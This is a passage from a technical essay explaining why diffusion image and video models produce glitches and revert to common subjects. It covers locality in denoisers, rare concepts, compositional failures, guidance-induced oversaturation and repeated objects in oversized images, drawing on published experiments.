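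The example also differs from mode interpolation in that fresh noise during sampling would not remove the extra blob. Noise can free a sample stuck in a gap between modes, but a picture with two blobs is as stable an outcome for the local model as a picture with one.

### Why networks with a long reach stay local

The receptive field of a transformer, or of a U-Net (a convolutional network that shrinks the grid midway), can already cover the whole picture, so a longer reach may not be the remedy. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, trained both types on CIFAR10 and measured which input pixels affected each output pixel. The two networks relied on much the same small neighbourhood, which shrank in both as the noise fell.

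They attribute the locality to the photographs. It already appears in the Wiener filter, the best denoiser that only adds up pixel values with fixed weights. For example, two neighbouring pixels might vary around zero, each with a variance of 1, and have a correlation of 0.9. When the noise also has a variance of 1, the filter estimates the first pixel as 0.37 times its own noisy value plus 0.28 times its neighbour's. When the noise variance is 0.01, the weights are 0.95 and 0.04. If the pixels were uncorrelated, the neighbour's weight would be zero at every noise level.

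For a whole image, the filter splits the data into uncorrelated patterns of variation, called principal components, and multiplies each by λ²/(λ²+σ²), where λ² is the variance of the pattern and σ² is the variance of the noise. In varied photographs, nearby pixels tend to be alike and distant ones much less so, so the filter is local whatever the network. Niedoba and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, propose a related reason: local denoising comes close to the training objective over much of the training distribution, so a network would gain little from using more of the picture.

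If this is right, different data should produce different windows. Lukoianov and colleagues found this with portraits in which every face has the same size and position. The network's estimate for a pixel near one eye depended on a structured pattern of distant pixels, in line with correlations such as those between the two eyes. They also added a faint W to every CIFAR10 image, in a random colour each time, and trained a new U-Net on these images. The pixels of the W varied together, and the network became sensitive to the whole W even under light noise, when its window would normally have shrunk to a small spot.

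They then built their own formula, which replaces Kamb and Ganguli's square windows with areas calculated from the correlations in the data. The table shows how well several predictors matched a trained U-Net without attention, measured by the average r² over 128 pictures. A negative value means the prediction was worse than a flat average.

| Predictor | CIFAR10 | Aligned faces | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
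| Exact score of the training set | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Formula of Kamb and Ganguli | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Formula of Niedoba and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Formula of Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Second U-Net, trained from another random start | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Kamb and Ganguli's formula does far worse here than in their own tests, and on the faces it erased the eyes. Their tests used different networks and reported medians rather than averages, but the size of the gap suggests that a near-perfect match depends a good deal on the network. I think the last row matters more than the order of the formulas. On CIFAR10 and digits, two separately trained networks match each other much better than any formula matches either one, so the networks have learned something in common that none of these theories captures.

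Architecture still sets an upper limit. In Kamb and Ganguli's tests, the simpler of their two networks had a window of at most 17 by 17 pixels on 32-by-32 images and produced less structured faces than the U-Net. In the revised version of their paper, Lukoianov and colleagues accept that architecture affects quality but argue that its primary role is to capture the locality already in the data. Their analysis is limited because it uses only correlations between pairs of pixels and assumes that the pattern of influence is the same for every input.

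In the example with four sites, a blob at one site rules out a blob at any other, and the correlation between two sites is −1/3. With a hundred sites, the rule is just as strict, but the correlation is only about −0.01. A limb can also appear in a great many places, so a network that learns mostly from pairwise correlations would have very little to learn from.

### Correct letters in meaningless words

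Garbled text is the same kind of error, because the letters are well formed but spell nothing. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, using artificial scripts whose rules a program can check. In one script, each image shows a row of 8 or 16 brackets, with an even number of left brackets and an even number of right brackets. A random row follows this rule half the time.

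A U-Net with attention soon drew clear brackets, but half of its rows broke the rule. With 8 brackets, it eventually reproduced its training rows, though a quarter of its output was still wrong. With 16 brackets, it never did better than chance.

The rule is hard to use during sampling because it involves every bracket at once. Suppose noise covers the row and each of the other 15 brackets can be read with 90 per cent certainty. From those readings, the rule predicts the sixteenth bracket correctly only 52 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent certainty this rises to 87 per cent, but by then the sixteenth bracket is about as legible as the rest. Even a perfect denoiser would therefore get almost no help from the rule until late in sampling.

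In the other script, each image contains four handwritten digits, and the top two add up to the same total as the bottom two. Of the 10,000 ways to choose four digits, 670 satisfy this rule, and Lu and colleagues kept 200 of those out of training. The two sums matched in 20.6 per cent of the U-Net's images and about 90 per cent of a transformer's. But the transformer had memorised combinations instead of learning to add. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of the images showed one of the 200 correct combinations left out of training, whereas four digits drawn at random would do so 2 per cent of the time.

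Lu and colleagues measured how separately the networks treated the digits using the local dependency ratio, the share of a region's sensitivity to the input that comes from that same region. A ratio of 1 means that the rest of the picture has no influence. For the U-Net, the ratio in the top left digit stayed above 0.75 throughout training. For the transformer, it started high and fell between 30,000 and 50,000 training steps, just as the network began to memorise, to coordinate its digits and to produce correct sums.

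Lu and colleagues also prove, for a very simple network with small starting weights, that early training pushes each output to depend almost entirely on its own position. Once a network is fully local, it stays that way under further training. The proof requires rules in which each symbol is equally likely to take either value and any two symbols are independent, as in the bracket script. The sums don't meet the independence condition, although Lu and colleagues say they do. A high digit at the top left makes a high digit at the bottom left more likely, with a correlation of one third. The networks were still local at first, so the bias seems to extend beyond the cases the proof covers.

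The results were similar for real writing. Models trained on 1,000 common English words or 1,000 Chinese characters first produced blurs, then well-drawn letters or strokes in meaningless combinations, and finally copies of the training data. The ratio was also high when two large models, FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, drew text. This second result is weaker evidence, because any good denoiser relies mostly on nearby pixels once little noise is left.

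### What attention and scale repair

Attention improves coherence. Kamb and Ganguli's formula matched the images from a published U-Net with attention at a median r² of 0.77 on CIFAR10, against 0.48 for the exact score. Some of the network's images were as incoherent as the formula's mosaics, and others were coherent but looked little like them. In the largest group, the network seemed to have formed a coherent object from the mosaic, often by separating it from the background and smoothing the rest. *Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models* (Finn, Keller and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to a convolutional network with one attention layer at the end. The extended theory predicts that attention arranges local features consistently across the whole image, and Finn and colleagues confirmed this on a dataset they designed for the purpose.

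It is less clear how much of the attention has to be long-range. In *Palette* (2021), a study of tasks such as filling in missing parts of photographs, attention over the whole image gave better results than convolutions alone, even when the convolutional network was 15 per cent larger. Attention restricted to small areas did worse than convolutions. But *Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention?* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion still produced coherent pictures with every self-attention layer limited to windows of 13 by 13 cells. The two results can be reconciled because older versions of Stable Diffusion shrink a grid of 64 by 64 cells to 16 by 16 and then 8 by 8 inside the network, and at those sizes a window of 13 by 13 cells covers most or all of the picture. The experiment shows that long-range attention is unnecessary in many layers, but it doesn't remove long-range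 contact from the network.

Attention alone is not enough to get anatomy right. SDXL uses a lot of it, yet Li and colleagues' raters found errors in nearly all the pictures it made from their difficult prompts. FLUX.1-dev, a larger and newer model, had roughly half the error rate, but nobody outside the companies can say how much of the improvement came from size, data or design. The sums experiment suggests one way scale could help. A larger model trained on more pictures can store more complete arrangements, such as common words and common poses, and would then fail mainly on arrangements it has not stored. I expect this explains part of the improvement, though no experiment described here tests it on a commercial model.

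Prompts help with lettering more often than with limbs, because a prompt can give the exact word but rarely describes how a gymnast's legs should be arranged. When a user asks for a shop sign that reads "OPEN", the conditioning supplies the whole word to every part of the picture, so the O and the N can both be correct without any direct exchange of information between them. Lu and colleagues' artificial scripts came without prompts, so a model could get a combination right only by coordinating the symbols with one another.

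## Rare subjects and unfamiliar combinations

A word in the prompt helps only if the model has learned what the thing it names looks like. Many photographs include "OPEN" signs, but few show an ocarina, a small clay wind instrument, so the model may not have learned what one looks like. Photographs of pandas and of blue things are both plentiful, so a model asked for a blue panda knows both parts but must combine them in a way it has hardly ever seen.

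### How performance depends on frequency

The best-known measurement of what rarity costs comes from Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They collected 4,029 concepts (objects, scenes and activities) from 27 standard tests and counted how many captioned pictures in five public training sets contained each one. A picture counted only if its caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging program also found it in the picture. They then compared these counts with the scores of 34 models, 10 of which match pictures to text and 24 of which generate pictures. Scores rose linearly only as frequency rose exponentially, which as a formula is

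score = a + b · log₁₀(n)

Here n is the number of training pictures that contain the concept, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in n adds b points, whether n goes from 100 to 1,000 or from 100,000 to a million.

Suppose a generator draws a subject correctly 30 per cent of the time after training on 1,000 pictures of it, and gains 10 percentage points with each tenfold increase. It would need a million pictures to reach 60 per cent and a billion to reach 90 per cent. A billion is more than twice the total number of pictures in the largest of the five training sets. Doubling the number of pictures of the subject would add only about three percentage points.

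Most subjects fall far short of these numbers. More than two thirds of the concepts that Udandarao and colleagues checked were extremely rare relative to the size of the training sets. Crawling the web again doesn't help much, because mostly the same concepts were rare across the training sets they compared, even though those sets differed greatly in size and selection.

For generators, the evidence is weaker than the formula suggests. The main result uses an aesthetic score, an automatic rating of how attractive a picture is. An attractive photograph of the wrong bird can score well, so the score can miss reversions entirely. An automatic measure of how well the picture matches the prompt showed a similar trend, but human ratings from an earlier evaluation showed no consistent trend. The researchers repeated their analysis after removing the 50 million training pictures most similar to the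 test pictures and still found the trend, but they did this only for the matching models.

They therefore ran a small study. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated headshots of 360 public figures, and six participants compared each one with a real photograph and said whether it was accurate ("yes", "somewhat" or "no"). Accuracy again rose with the logarithm of how often the person's name appeared in the captions. This is better evidence, because an attractive portrait of the wrong person counts as a failure. But faces are an extreme case, because a person's name doesn't indicate what they look like. A model that has never seen a wormsnake can at least use the words "worm" and "snake".

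Udandarao and colleagues also asked three generators for some of the 290 rarest concepts on their list. The models drew the wrong thing when asked for a chuck-will's-widow, a nocturnal bird. They also misrepresented pizza tossing and cricket bowling, and showed no sign of having learned what an ocarina is. All the generators in the study predate 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how large these effects are in current products. Performance on rare concepts lagged less as models grew, at least in the matching models.

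### Why the common version wins

Frequency alone can't explain why models fail to draw a blue panda, since pandas and the colour blue are both common. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) includes examples of Stable Diffusion 2.1 drawing lizards and goldfish in unusual colours. When the prompt asked for a coloured panda, the model changed the colour of the background or the lighting instead of the panda. The researchers suspect that the training data contained no pandas in different colours.

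A model could make this mistake even if it had learned its captions perfectly. If 1,000 training pictures have captions containing both "blue" and "panda", 990 of them might show an ordinary panda near something blue, such as a blanket or the sky, and the other ten a blue toy panda. A denoiser trained to predict these pictures should then draw an ordinary panda 99 times out of 100. That correctly reflects the training data, but a user who wanted blue fur will usually get an ordinary panda instead.

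Real captions also do not always match their pictures. Udandarao and colleagues found no concept shared by the caption and the picture in 14 per cent of the pairs in LAION-Aesthetics, the dataset used to train the generators in the frequency study. Training on such pairs teaches a model that a word in the caption may correspond to nothing in the picture.

### Learning the parts before the combination

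Okawa and colleagues studied combinations with a small diffusion model and 5,000 pictures of single shapes. Each shape was a circle or a triangle, large or small, and red or blue, for eight possible combinations. Three digits, one for each property, replaced the caption, so the model could not fail by misreading a sentence. The training set covered four combinations: large red circles, large red triangles, small red circles and large blue circles. The model therefore saw each property change on its own.

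By the fourth pass through the data, the model had roughly learned shape and size, but it drew mostly in red until about the tenth pass. Red was the colour of three of the four training combinations. Around the twentieth pass, it got blue right in combinations that differ from a training combination in one property, such as a small blue circle. The small blue triangle differs from every training combination in at least two properties, and the model did not get its colour right until about the fortieth pass.

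The delay makes sense because a picture is right only if all its properties are right, so the chances multiply. A model that gets shape right 95 per cent of the time, size 95 per cent and colour 10 per cent will get all three right only 9 per cent of the time. If colour improves to 90 per cent, the figure jumps to 81 per cent. Okawa and colleagues describe this jump as the emergence of a new ability. The average of the three scores rises much more smoothly, so the jump comes from requiring all three properties to be right at once, which is the right standard for a user, and not from a sudden change in how the network learns.

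They add a simple model of the timing. If a combination needs n separate skills, each has a probability p of appearing at any training step, and the network never loses a skill, then the probability of having all of them after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.05, a single skill reaches a probability of 90 per cent after 45 steps, a combination of three skills after 66 and a combination of ten after 89. Adding skills to a combination therefore takes surprisingly few extra steps, provided that the network learns each skill separately.

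Another experiment removed that condition. In its training set, every small shape was a blue triangle. When prompted for small circles, the model drew small triangles. It could draw circles and small shapes, but it had learned smallness only as a feature of triangles. Further training on large blue triangles did not help. When the researchers added the missing small circles, the new images overwrote what the model had learned before. Black and white fur is probably tied to pandas in much the same way.

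The number of training pictures also matters. About ten pictures of large blue circles were enough for the model to start changing colours, but it learned to change shapes only once the number of large red triangles had passed a threshold. The model needed more of these pictures to learn combinations outside the training set than those inside it. On photographs of celebrities, with gender, smile and hair colour as the three properties, the model again learned combinations in order of their distance from the training data, with one exception.

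### Rare pairs and altered rules in newer models

More recent generators draw simple rare pairings fairly well. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on 113 rare pairs of concepts and a matching set of common pairs. An AI judge gave each picture 1 if both things were present and correctly related, 0.5 if the relation was slightly off or one thing was partly malformed, and 0 if something was missing, badly blended or wrongly related. The models averaged between 0.92 and 0.99 on the common pairs and between 0.80 and 0.90 on the rare ones.

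The title refers to Bertrand Russell's turkey, which expects food every morning because it has always been fed, but is killed at Thanksgiving. In the main test, each of 1,092 scenes comes in three versions. The first follows ordinary laws of nature or society. The second changes a law and describes what the picture should show as a result. The third gives only the changed law. The table shows the scores of five of the 14 models, as judged by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The scores are weighted averages of answers about each picture, not percentages of successful pictures.

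| Model | Ordinary law | Changed law, result described | Changed law, result left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

Gemini also wrote the prompts and the questions, and Nano Banana Pro belongs to the same family of models. A second judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, nevertheless ranked Nano Banana Pro first in all three columns. Lei and colleagues suggest that a stronger grasp of the ordinary world can make it harder to draw a different one. Qwen-Image's scores from the second judge fit this idea, since it beats FLUX.2-dev on ordinary scenes but clearly loses to it on changed ones. However, the four commercial models score highest of all 14 in every column, so models that are better at ordinary scenes are generally better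 at changed ones too.

The middle column is the most relevant to reversion because its prompts describe the desired picture, so the model doesn't have to deduce it. FLUX.2-dev still loses more than a third of its score there.

A separate test measures only how well models follow rules. Its 198 prompts describe simple symbolic scenes based on 33 rules, each in ordinary and altered forms (gravity that pulls sideways, for example). The ten open models scored only 0.19 to 0.61 on the ordinary rules and 0.07 to 0.53 on the altered ones. Two of them already followed the ordinary rules poorly, and altering the rules hardly changed their scores. FLUX.2-dev went from 0.53 to 0.52, and Qwen-Image stayed at 0.40.

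Lei and colleagues conclude that reasoning about rules is a more serious bottleneck than combining things. The low scores on ordinary rules support this conclusion. Their claim that rule scores fall to 37 per cent of the ordinary level does not support it, because that figure comes from a single model, Janus-Pro-7B, which fell from 0.19 to 0.07. The typical model kept nearly 90 per cent of its ordinary score in both tests, so unfamiliarity lowered scores about as much for pairs as for rules. The models were already much worse at rules in the ordinary tests.

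Some kinds of pairing are much harder than others. In *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 to 30 prompts for each of 27 kinds of failure and had humans judge whether the pictures from five open models were right. On colour prompts, such as one for a miniature red sheep driving a white car, four of the models succeeded at least 93 per cent of the time, and the oldest, SDXL, succeeded 40 per cent of the time. On prompts for the opposite of a normal relation, the best two models succeeded 6.7 per cent of the time, and two others never did.

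Objects in unusual colours and reversed relations are both rare in photographs. Colour may be easier for a model because it varies freely across most objects, so the model can learn red separately from the things that are red. A reversed relation, such as a rabbit chasing a fox, differs from the ordinary one only in word order, so a picture of a fox chasing a rabbit still matches every word of the request. The prompts in FineGRAIN were also designed to make models fail, so its success rates are not typical of everyday use.

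### Named dances and counting on fingers

None of the 36 clips in the reporters' test of generated dance showed the requested dance. The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026) lists the nine dances, which include the Macarena and the chicken dance. People have filmed both at many weddings, so a lack of footage can't easily explain those failures. A lack of captions might, since people who upload wedding videos don't necessarily name every dance in them.

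The name was probably not the only problem, because describing the movement didn't fix the failures. The prompt for a move called the sprinkler specified one hand behind the neck and the other sweeping in a wide arc, but no model performed it. The Markup also tried detailed step-by-step instructions for each dance, and the results were no more accurate than with simpler prompts. Perhaps the models can't assemble a dance from verbal instructions, or perhaps they had never learned some of the movements, but the test can't separate these explanations.

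The test was also small. Each model received each prompt once, and one reviewer scored most of the clips, while dancers judged the cultural dances. The reporters had ChatGPT edit all the prompts to follow OpenAI's guide for Sora 2, so the other three models might have done better with prompts written for them.

Many of the clips that got the dance wrong still looked good. The choreographer Emma Andre called one clip from Google's Veo 3.1 "staggeringly lifelike", although it did not show the exercise from Lester Horton's modern dance technique that the prompt requested. Nadia Arambula, who teaches Jalisco folklorico, told The Markup that she had to stop a clip to catch its imperfections and might have missed them while scrolling. But she saw at once that the footwork, posture and skirt movement were wrong.

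In March 2026, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha, a programmer known on X as fofr asked an AI model for a video of a man counting from one to ten and holding up the matching number of fingers. The man and his kitchen looked real, and he got "one" right. After that, he repeated a meaningless sound or said "ten" while holding up three fingers, and he rarely raised more than three. The request became a challenge on social media, and other users tried it with Sora, Veo and Kling. None of these models got the whole count right.

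Soha doesn't say how many attempts people made or how they worded them, so this anecdote can't give a failure rate, but it is still a useful example. A hand with three raised fingers is normal and might look right to a viewer with the sound off. The request, however, requires ten common gestures in a fixed order, each matched to a spoken word. By the multiplication above, a model that got each number right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would complete the count only 35 per cent of the time. The errors in these clips were far more frequent than that, so the models must also be weak on the individual numbers.

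### Changing the words instead of the model

One way to repair a failed request is to describe the subject instead of naming it, since the name brings the common picture with it. Someone who wants a blue panda could ask for a stocky bear with round ears, dark eye patches and bright blue fur. Lei and colleagues tested this on the prompts that change a law and describe the result. They replaced the names of the key objects or properties with descriptions and kept the changed law.

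All ten open models improved, by 0.01 to 0.09. FLUX.2-dev gained the most, rising from 0.42 to 0.51 on the stricter second judge's scale. Half the models gained 0.02 or less, and for most of these, changing the seed alone can shift the score by about as much. But all ten models would rarely move in the same direction by chance, so the effect is probably real but small for most models.

Rewording the prompt doesn't change the network, so if FLUX.2-dev draws a scene correctly afterwards, it could already draw it, and the original name had led it to the common version. Some reversions are therefore failures to use knowledge the model has. A description may also work partly because it is more specific than a name, but the conclusion is the same, because the extra words don't teach the network anything either.

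Letting a model reason in words before drawing produced a larger gain. BAGEL, an open model, scored 0.29 on the same prompts, and its reasoning variant scored 0.44. The variant also did better on rare pairs (0.90 against 0.83). This again suggests that the model already contained much of the visual knowledge, and that the difficulty lay in turning an unusual request into a plan for a picture.

Neither method can supply knowledge that a model never learned. Describing an ocarina helps only if the model can assemble one from shapes it knows, and no ordinary description will reproduce a particular person's face. The detailed dance instructions also failed. Even FLUX.2-dev still scored far below its 0.81 on ordinary scenes after its gain, so either the model lacks the knowledge or these rewordings don't get the model to use it.

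### How often the result is a reversion or a glitch

Most of these tests don't record how a picture failed. Lei and colleagues give a zero both to a picture with one thing missing and to one where two things have melted together, although the first may be a reversion and the second is a glitch. The human judgements in FineGRAIN are only "right" or "wrong".

In the dance test, 11 of the 36 clips (31 per cent) had a glitch, such as a head that turned separately from its body, and nearly all of the other 25 were reversions. If the clips were a random sample of such requests, the true share with a glitch could plausibly be from about a fifth to nearly a half.

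It is also unclear how many of the 11 glitches came from the unfamiliar request. Dancing is hard for video models even when the prompt doesn't specify a dance, and The Markup generated no freestyle dancing for comparison. The reversions are easier to attribute to the unfamiliar request, because the model visibly replaced what the prompt named.

Visible glitches were less common than reversions in the one test that allows a count. There is no comparable count for still images, but the examples point towards reversion, with an ordinary panda in blue light, the wrong bird and a small triangle in place of a small circle. Blended objects also occur often enough for Lei and colleagues to include them in their scoring rules, and they are to be expected when a request falls between two familiar pictures. The risk of reversion depends mostly on the kind of request. Current open models handle most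 simple rare pairs, while the models in the dance test failed on every named dance.

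## Guidance strength, image size and clip length outside the trained range

The sampler's settings can also make a request for a common subject fail. Portraits are among the most frequent subjects in any training set, but a portrait can have garish skin if the guidance is too strong, or two heads if the image is twice as large as any the network was trained on.

### Going past the prompted prediction

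At every step with guidance, the denoiser runs twice, once with the prompt and once without. Many denoisers estimate the noise instead of the clean image, which amounts to the same thing, because removing the estimated noise from the noisy image leaves an estimate of the clean one. If ε_c is the noise prediction with the prompt and ε_u the prediction without it, the sampler uses

ε̂ = ε_u + w(ε_c − ε_u)

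A guidance weight w of 0 ignores the prompt, and a weight of 1 gives the prompted prediction unchanged. At w = 7.5 the formula equals ε_c + 6.5(ε_c − ε_u), so the sampler goes beyond the prompted prediction by 6.5 times the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions.

Guidance multiplies the difference between the prompted and unprompted estimates of the clean image by the same factor. Suppose a pixel can range from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and the denoiser estimates 0.2 without the prompt and 0.4 with it. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the guided estimate is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 1.7, which is above the maximum of 1. Latent values have no fixed limits, but guidance can still push them outside the range that the encoder produces for real pictures.

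One network normally makes both predictions. Its developers withhold the caption from 10 to 20 per cent of the training examples so that it also learns to work without one (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024, *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*). Training therefore covers each prediction but not the extrapolation.

### Why some guidance removes malformed pictures

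Guidance makes images match the prompt better, but it also makes them malformed less often, which the better match doesn't obviously explain. *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) traces the second effect to a bias in weak models. Training heavily penalizes a model for giving too little probability to any real image, so a network of limited capacity spreads its probability too widely, including into empty regions near the data. The malformed images are samples from those regions, much as in mode interpolation.

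The prediction without a prompt is harder to learn because it has to cover every subject and gets only a small share of the training, so it spreads its probability even more widely than the prompted prediction. Guidance subtracts the unprompted score from the prompted score, multiplies the difference by (w − 1), and adds the result to the prompted score. Because the unprompted distribution is more spread out, this difference tends to point back towards the data.

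For example, let the prompted and unprompted models' distributions be bell curves centred on zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. At x = 3 their scores are −3 and −0.75. With w = 2 the guided score is −3 − 2.25 = −5.25, so the sampler pulls a stray value back nearly twice as hard as it would with the prompted model alone. Because both curves have the same centre, the extra pull comes entirely from the difference in how tightly the two models fit.

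If this is right, the prompt should be unnecessary. Karras and colleagues tested that with a method they call autoguidance, which replaces the unprompted prediction with one from a smaller, less trained version of the same model, given the same condition as the main one. The table gives FID scores for two models that generate pictures of a named class of object. FID is a statistic that compares a large set of generated images with a set of real ones, and lower scores are better.

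| Sampling method | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 2.56 | 1.91 |
| Standard guidance | 2.23 | 1.81 |
| Standard guidance in the middle steps only | 1.68 | 1.40 |
| Guidance by a weaker version | 1.34 | 1.25 |

The most telling result, which is not in the table, is that autoguidance lowered the small model's FID from 11.67 to 3.86 when it generated images without class labels. Since there was no label, the gain can't have come from matching one more closely.

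A further experiment by Karras and colleagues shows that the weaker model helps only if it makes the same mistakes as the stronger one and makes them worse. They damaged a good model by randomly switching off 5 per cent of its units, which raised its FID from 2.56 to 4.98. Guiding it with a copy that had 10 per cent switched off brought the FID back to 2.55. Guidance undid damage from extra input noise in the same way. But it gave no improvement when one copy had units switched off and the other had extra noise.

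Such a partner is hard to find in practice, because the best one was an early snapshot of a smaller model, and developers of large generators rarely publish those. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) proposes running the main model a second time with some units switched off instead, although Karras and colleagues had tried artificially weakening an undamaged model without success. They could show only example pictures for DeepFloyd IF, a large text-to-image model. FID also measures how close the generated set as a whole is to real photographs, so the improved scores don't show how many extra legs were eliminated.

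In *Saddle-Free Guidance*, Yeats, Hannan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of increasing size on 16 artificial clusters and compared the learned score with the true one. For most of sampling, the error was largest midway between clusters. From the smallest network to the largest, the error fell tenfold within the clusters and threefold far outside them, but only by a factor of 1.3 between clusters. If the same holds for photographs, making models larger will not be enough to eliminate mode interpolation.

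Their remedy needs no second model. Along the line between two clusters, the log probability curves upwards, like the bottom of a valley, and the sampler can detect this by comparing the score at two nearby points. It then pushes the image along that line and out of the valley. This resembles the score sharpening of Chandran and colleagues, but it acts only in the direction where the curvature is most positive.

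### Why too much guidance distorts them

The extrapolation itself causes harm, even when the denoiser makes no mistakes. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues showed this on a one-dimensional example that used exact formulas instead of networks, so guidance had no errors to correct and could only make the samples worse. The prompted data formed two clusters. At a weight of 6, guidance drove the samples far outside the range of the data while the noise was still heavy, and one of the clusters received almost no samples. Switching guidance off for the noisiest steps brought samples back to both clusters.

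For real models they recommend applying guidance only in the middle of sampling. In the early steps it pushes pictures towards a handful of "template images" for each prompt, and in the late steps it has little effect. The large model in the table did best with guidance in just 6 of its 32 steps, which also allowed a higher weight, 2.0 instead of 1.2. In Stable Diffusion XL, limiting guidance to the middle steps kept the crisp look of strong guidance with less oversaturation.

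Template images are relevant to reversion because a user who raises the guidance weight after the model ignores an odd request may get a cleaner picture of the usual thing. In an example from Karras and colleagues, standard guidance gradually turned an unusual palace into an idealised one as the weight rose, whereas autoguidance kept more variety. The results differ because standard guidance compares predictions made with and without the prompt, and these differ in what the picture should contain, especially when little of it has formed. Autoguidance instead compares a strong and a weak version of the same model, both trained to produce the same range of pictures. Consistent with this explanation, limiting autoguidance to the middle steps made its results worse.

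Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Angle Domain Guidance*, attribute oversaturation to the norm of the latent image (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the average norm rose with the guidance weight, and latent images with larger norms decoded into more saturated pictures. They also prove that for a cluster on the outer edge of the data, a guided sample always ends up further out than an unguided one that starts from the same noise. The prompt moves the sample away from the average picture, and guidance pushes it further in the same direction. The proof assumes exact scores and clusters of identical shape, so it supports the direction of the effect but gives little indication of its size in a real model. Their remedy turns the estimate towards the prompt instead of stretching it, which keeps its norm below √2 times that of the prompted estimate.

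Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, looked for the part of the picture that causes oversaturation. They removed fine detail from the predictions at every step, and the pictures were still oversaturated, so the cause lies in the broad areas of colour. They then set the values for these areas to zero wherever those values had hardly changed since the previous step, which reduced the oversaturation. Zeroing the values that had changed a lot didn't help, and sometimes ruined the picture.

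Song and Lai suggest, as a "possible" root cause, that small adjustments in a constant direction add up. If a pixel starts at 0.5 and receives +0.1 at each of ten steps, a weight of 15 takes it to 0.5 + 15 × 10 × 0.1 = 15.5. They argue that in areas that change more, the adjustments correct themselves, for instance +0.3 followed by −0.2. But that pair adds 0.1 every two steps, so the adjustments in their example still accumulate, only more slowly.

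Weakening the static areas helped most at high guidance weights. In Stable Diffusion 2.1 at a weight of 15, it reduced average saturation from 0.39 to 0.32 and FID from 39.85 to 33.76. At a weight of 5, FID was slightly better without the correction. In Stable Diffusion XL at 15, an older correction reduced saturation slightly more (to 0.36, against 0.37) but left FID much higher (105.83, against 94.20), so excess saturation is evidently not the only problem with these images.

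These accounts describe the same overshoot, measured in different ways. A slight excess of colour over a large area changes thousands of numbers in the same direction, which increases the norm. A latent image with an abnormal norm is by definition outside the region where real pictures lie.

Why guidance works is still disputed. *CACFG* (Collins, Vice and colleagues, 2026) observes that existing explanations propose different mechanisms and do not extend rigorously to the deterministic samplers in common use. Besides the bias of weak models, it cites one proposal that guidance roughly approximates a distribution tilted towards the prompt, and another that guidance alternates denoising steps with corrective ones. The paper recasts guidance as a control problem, in which the sampler chooses a target at each step, with a penalty for straying from the unprompted estimate. Ordinary guidance is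 the best choice in this problem if there is no limit on how far away the target may lie.

That derivation explains less than it seems to, because it assumes from the start that the sampler maximises the quantity that guidance increases. The practical part is more informative. Encoders are trained to produce latent images that resemble random numbers with a variance of 1. A latent image in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16,384 numbers, so its norm should be close to √16,384 = 128. For random numbers of this kind, the norm is below 129.16 in 95 per cent of cases. At a guidance weight of 7.5, 40 per cent of the sampling paths that Collins and colleagues measured exceeded that limit. The limit is rough because real latent images only approximate random numbers, as Jin and colleagues concede when they rely on the same assumption.

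Shrinking every estimate that exceeded the limit gave equal or better FID in Stable Diffusion 1.5 at every guidance weight tested, with larger gains at higher weights. In Stable Diffusion XL, it slightly reduced fidelity and variety at the lowest weight, 10, but helped from moderate weights upwards. In one pair of examples at a weight of 15, the corrected picture had a clock face with the right numbers. A program trained to imitate human preferences still scored the uncorrected pictures higher. Collins and colleagues attribute this to the program's known bias towards saturated colour, which is plausible because their other measures of quality were mostly better for the corrected pictures.

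The limit's success is good evidence that overshoot causes much of the damage at high guidance weights. It is also consistent with Karras and colleagues' account of why guidance helps at moderate weights. Guidance helps because networks are imperfect, but it would overshoot even with a perfect network.

### Repeated objects in oversized pictures

Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on images of 512 by 512 pixels. When a user requests an image of 1,024 by 1,024, these models often draw the subject several times or give a body an impossible build. *ScaleCrafter* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that each copy usually looked reasonable by itself, but there were too many copies. The repetition gets worse as the image gets larger.

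An earlier study had attributed the wrong number of objects to attention, which has four times as many patches to compare at the larger size. He et al. tested this by dividing the patches into groups of the size used in training and running attention within each group. This barely changed the pictures. They then enlarged the receptive field of the convolutions, and the pictures had the right number of objects.

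They did this without any retraining, by spacing out the cells that each convolution reads. With a gap of one cell between neighbours, the nine weights of a three-by-three window cover a five-by-five area, so the window spans roughly the same share of a picture twice as wide as it did in training. Without this change, a window that covered a whole person in training covers only part of one. As with the local patches, the network then composes each region as if it were a complete picture, and the prompt applies equally to every region.

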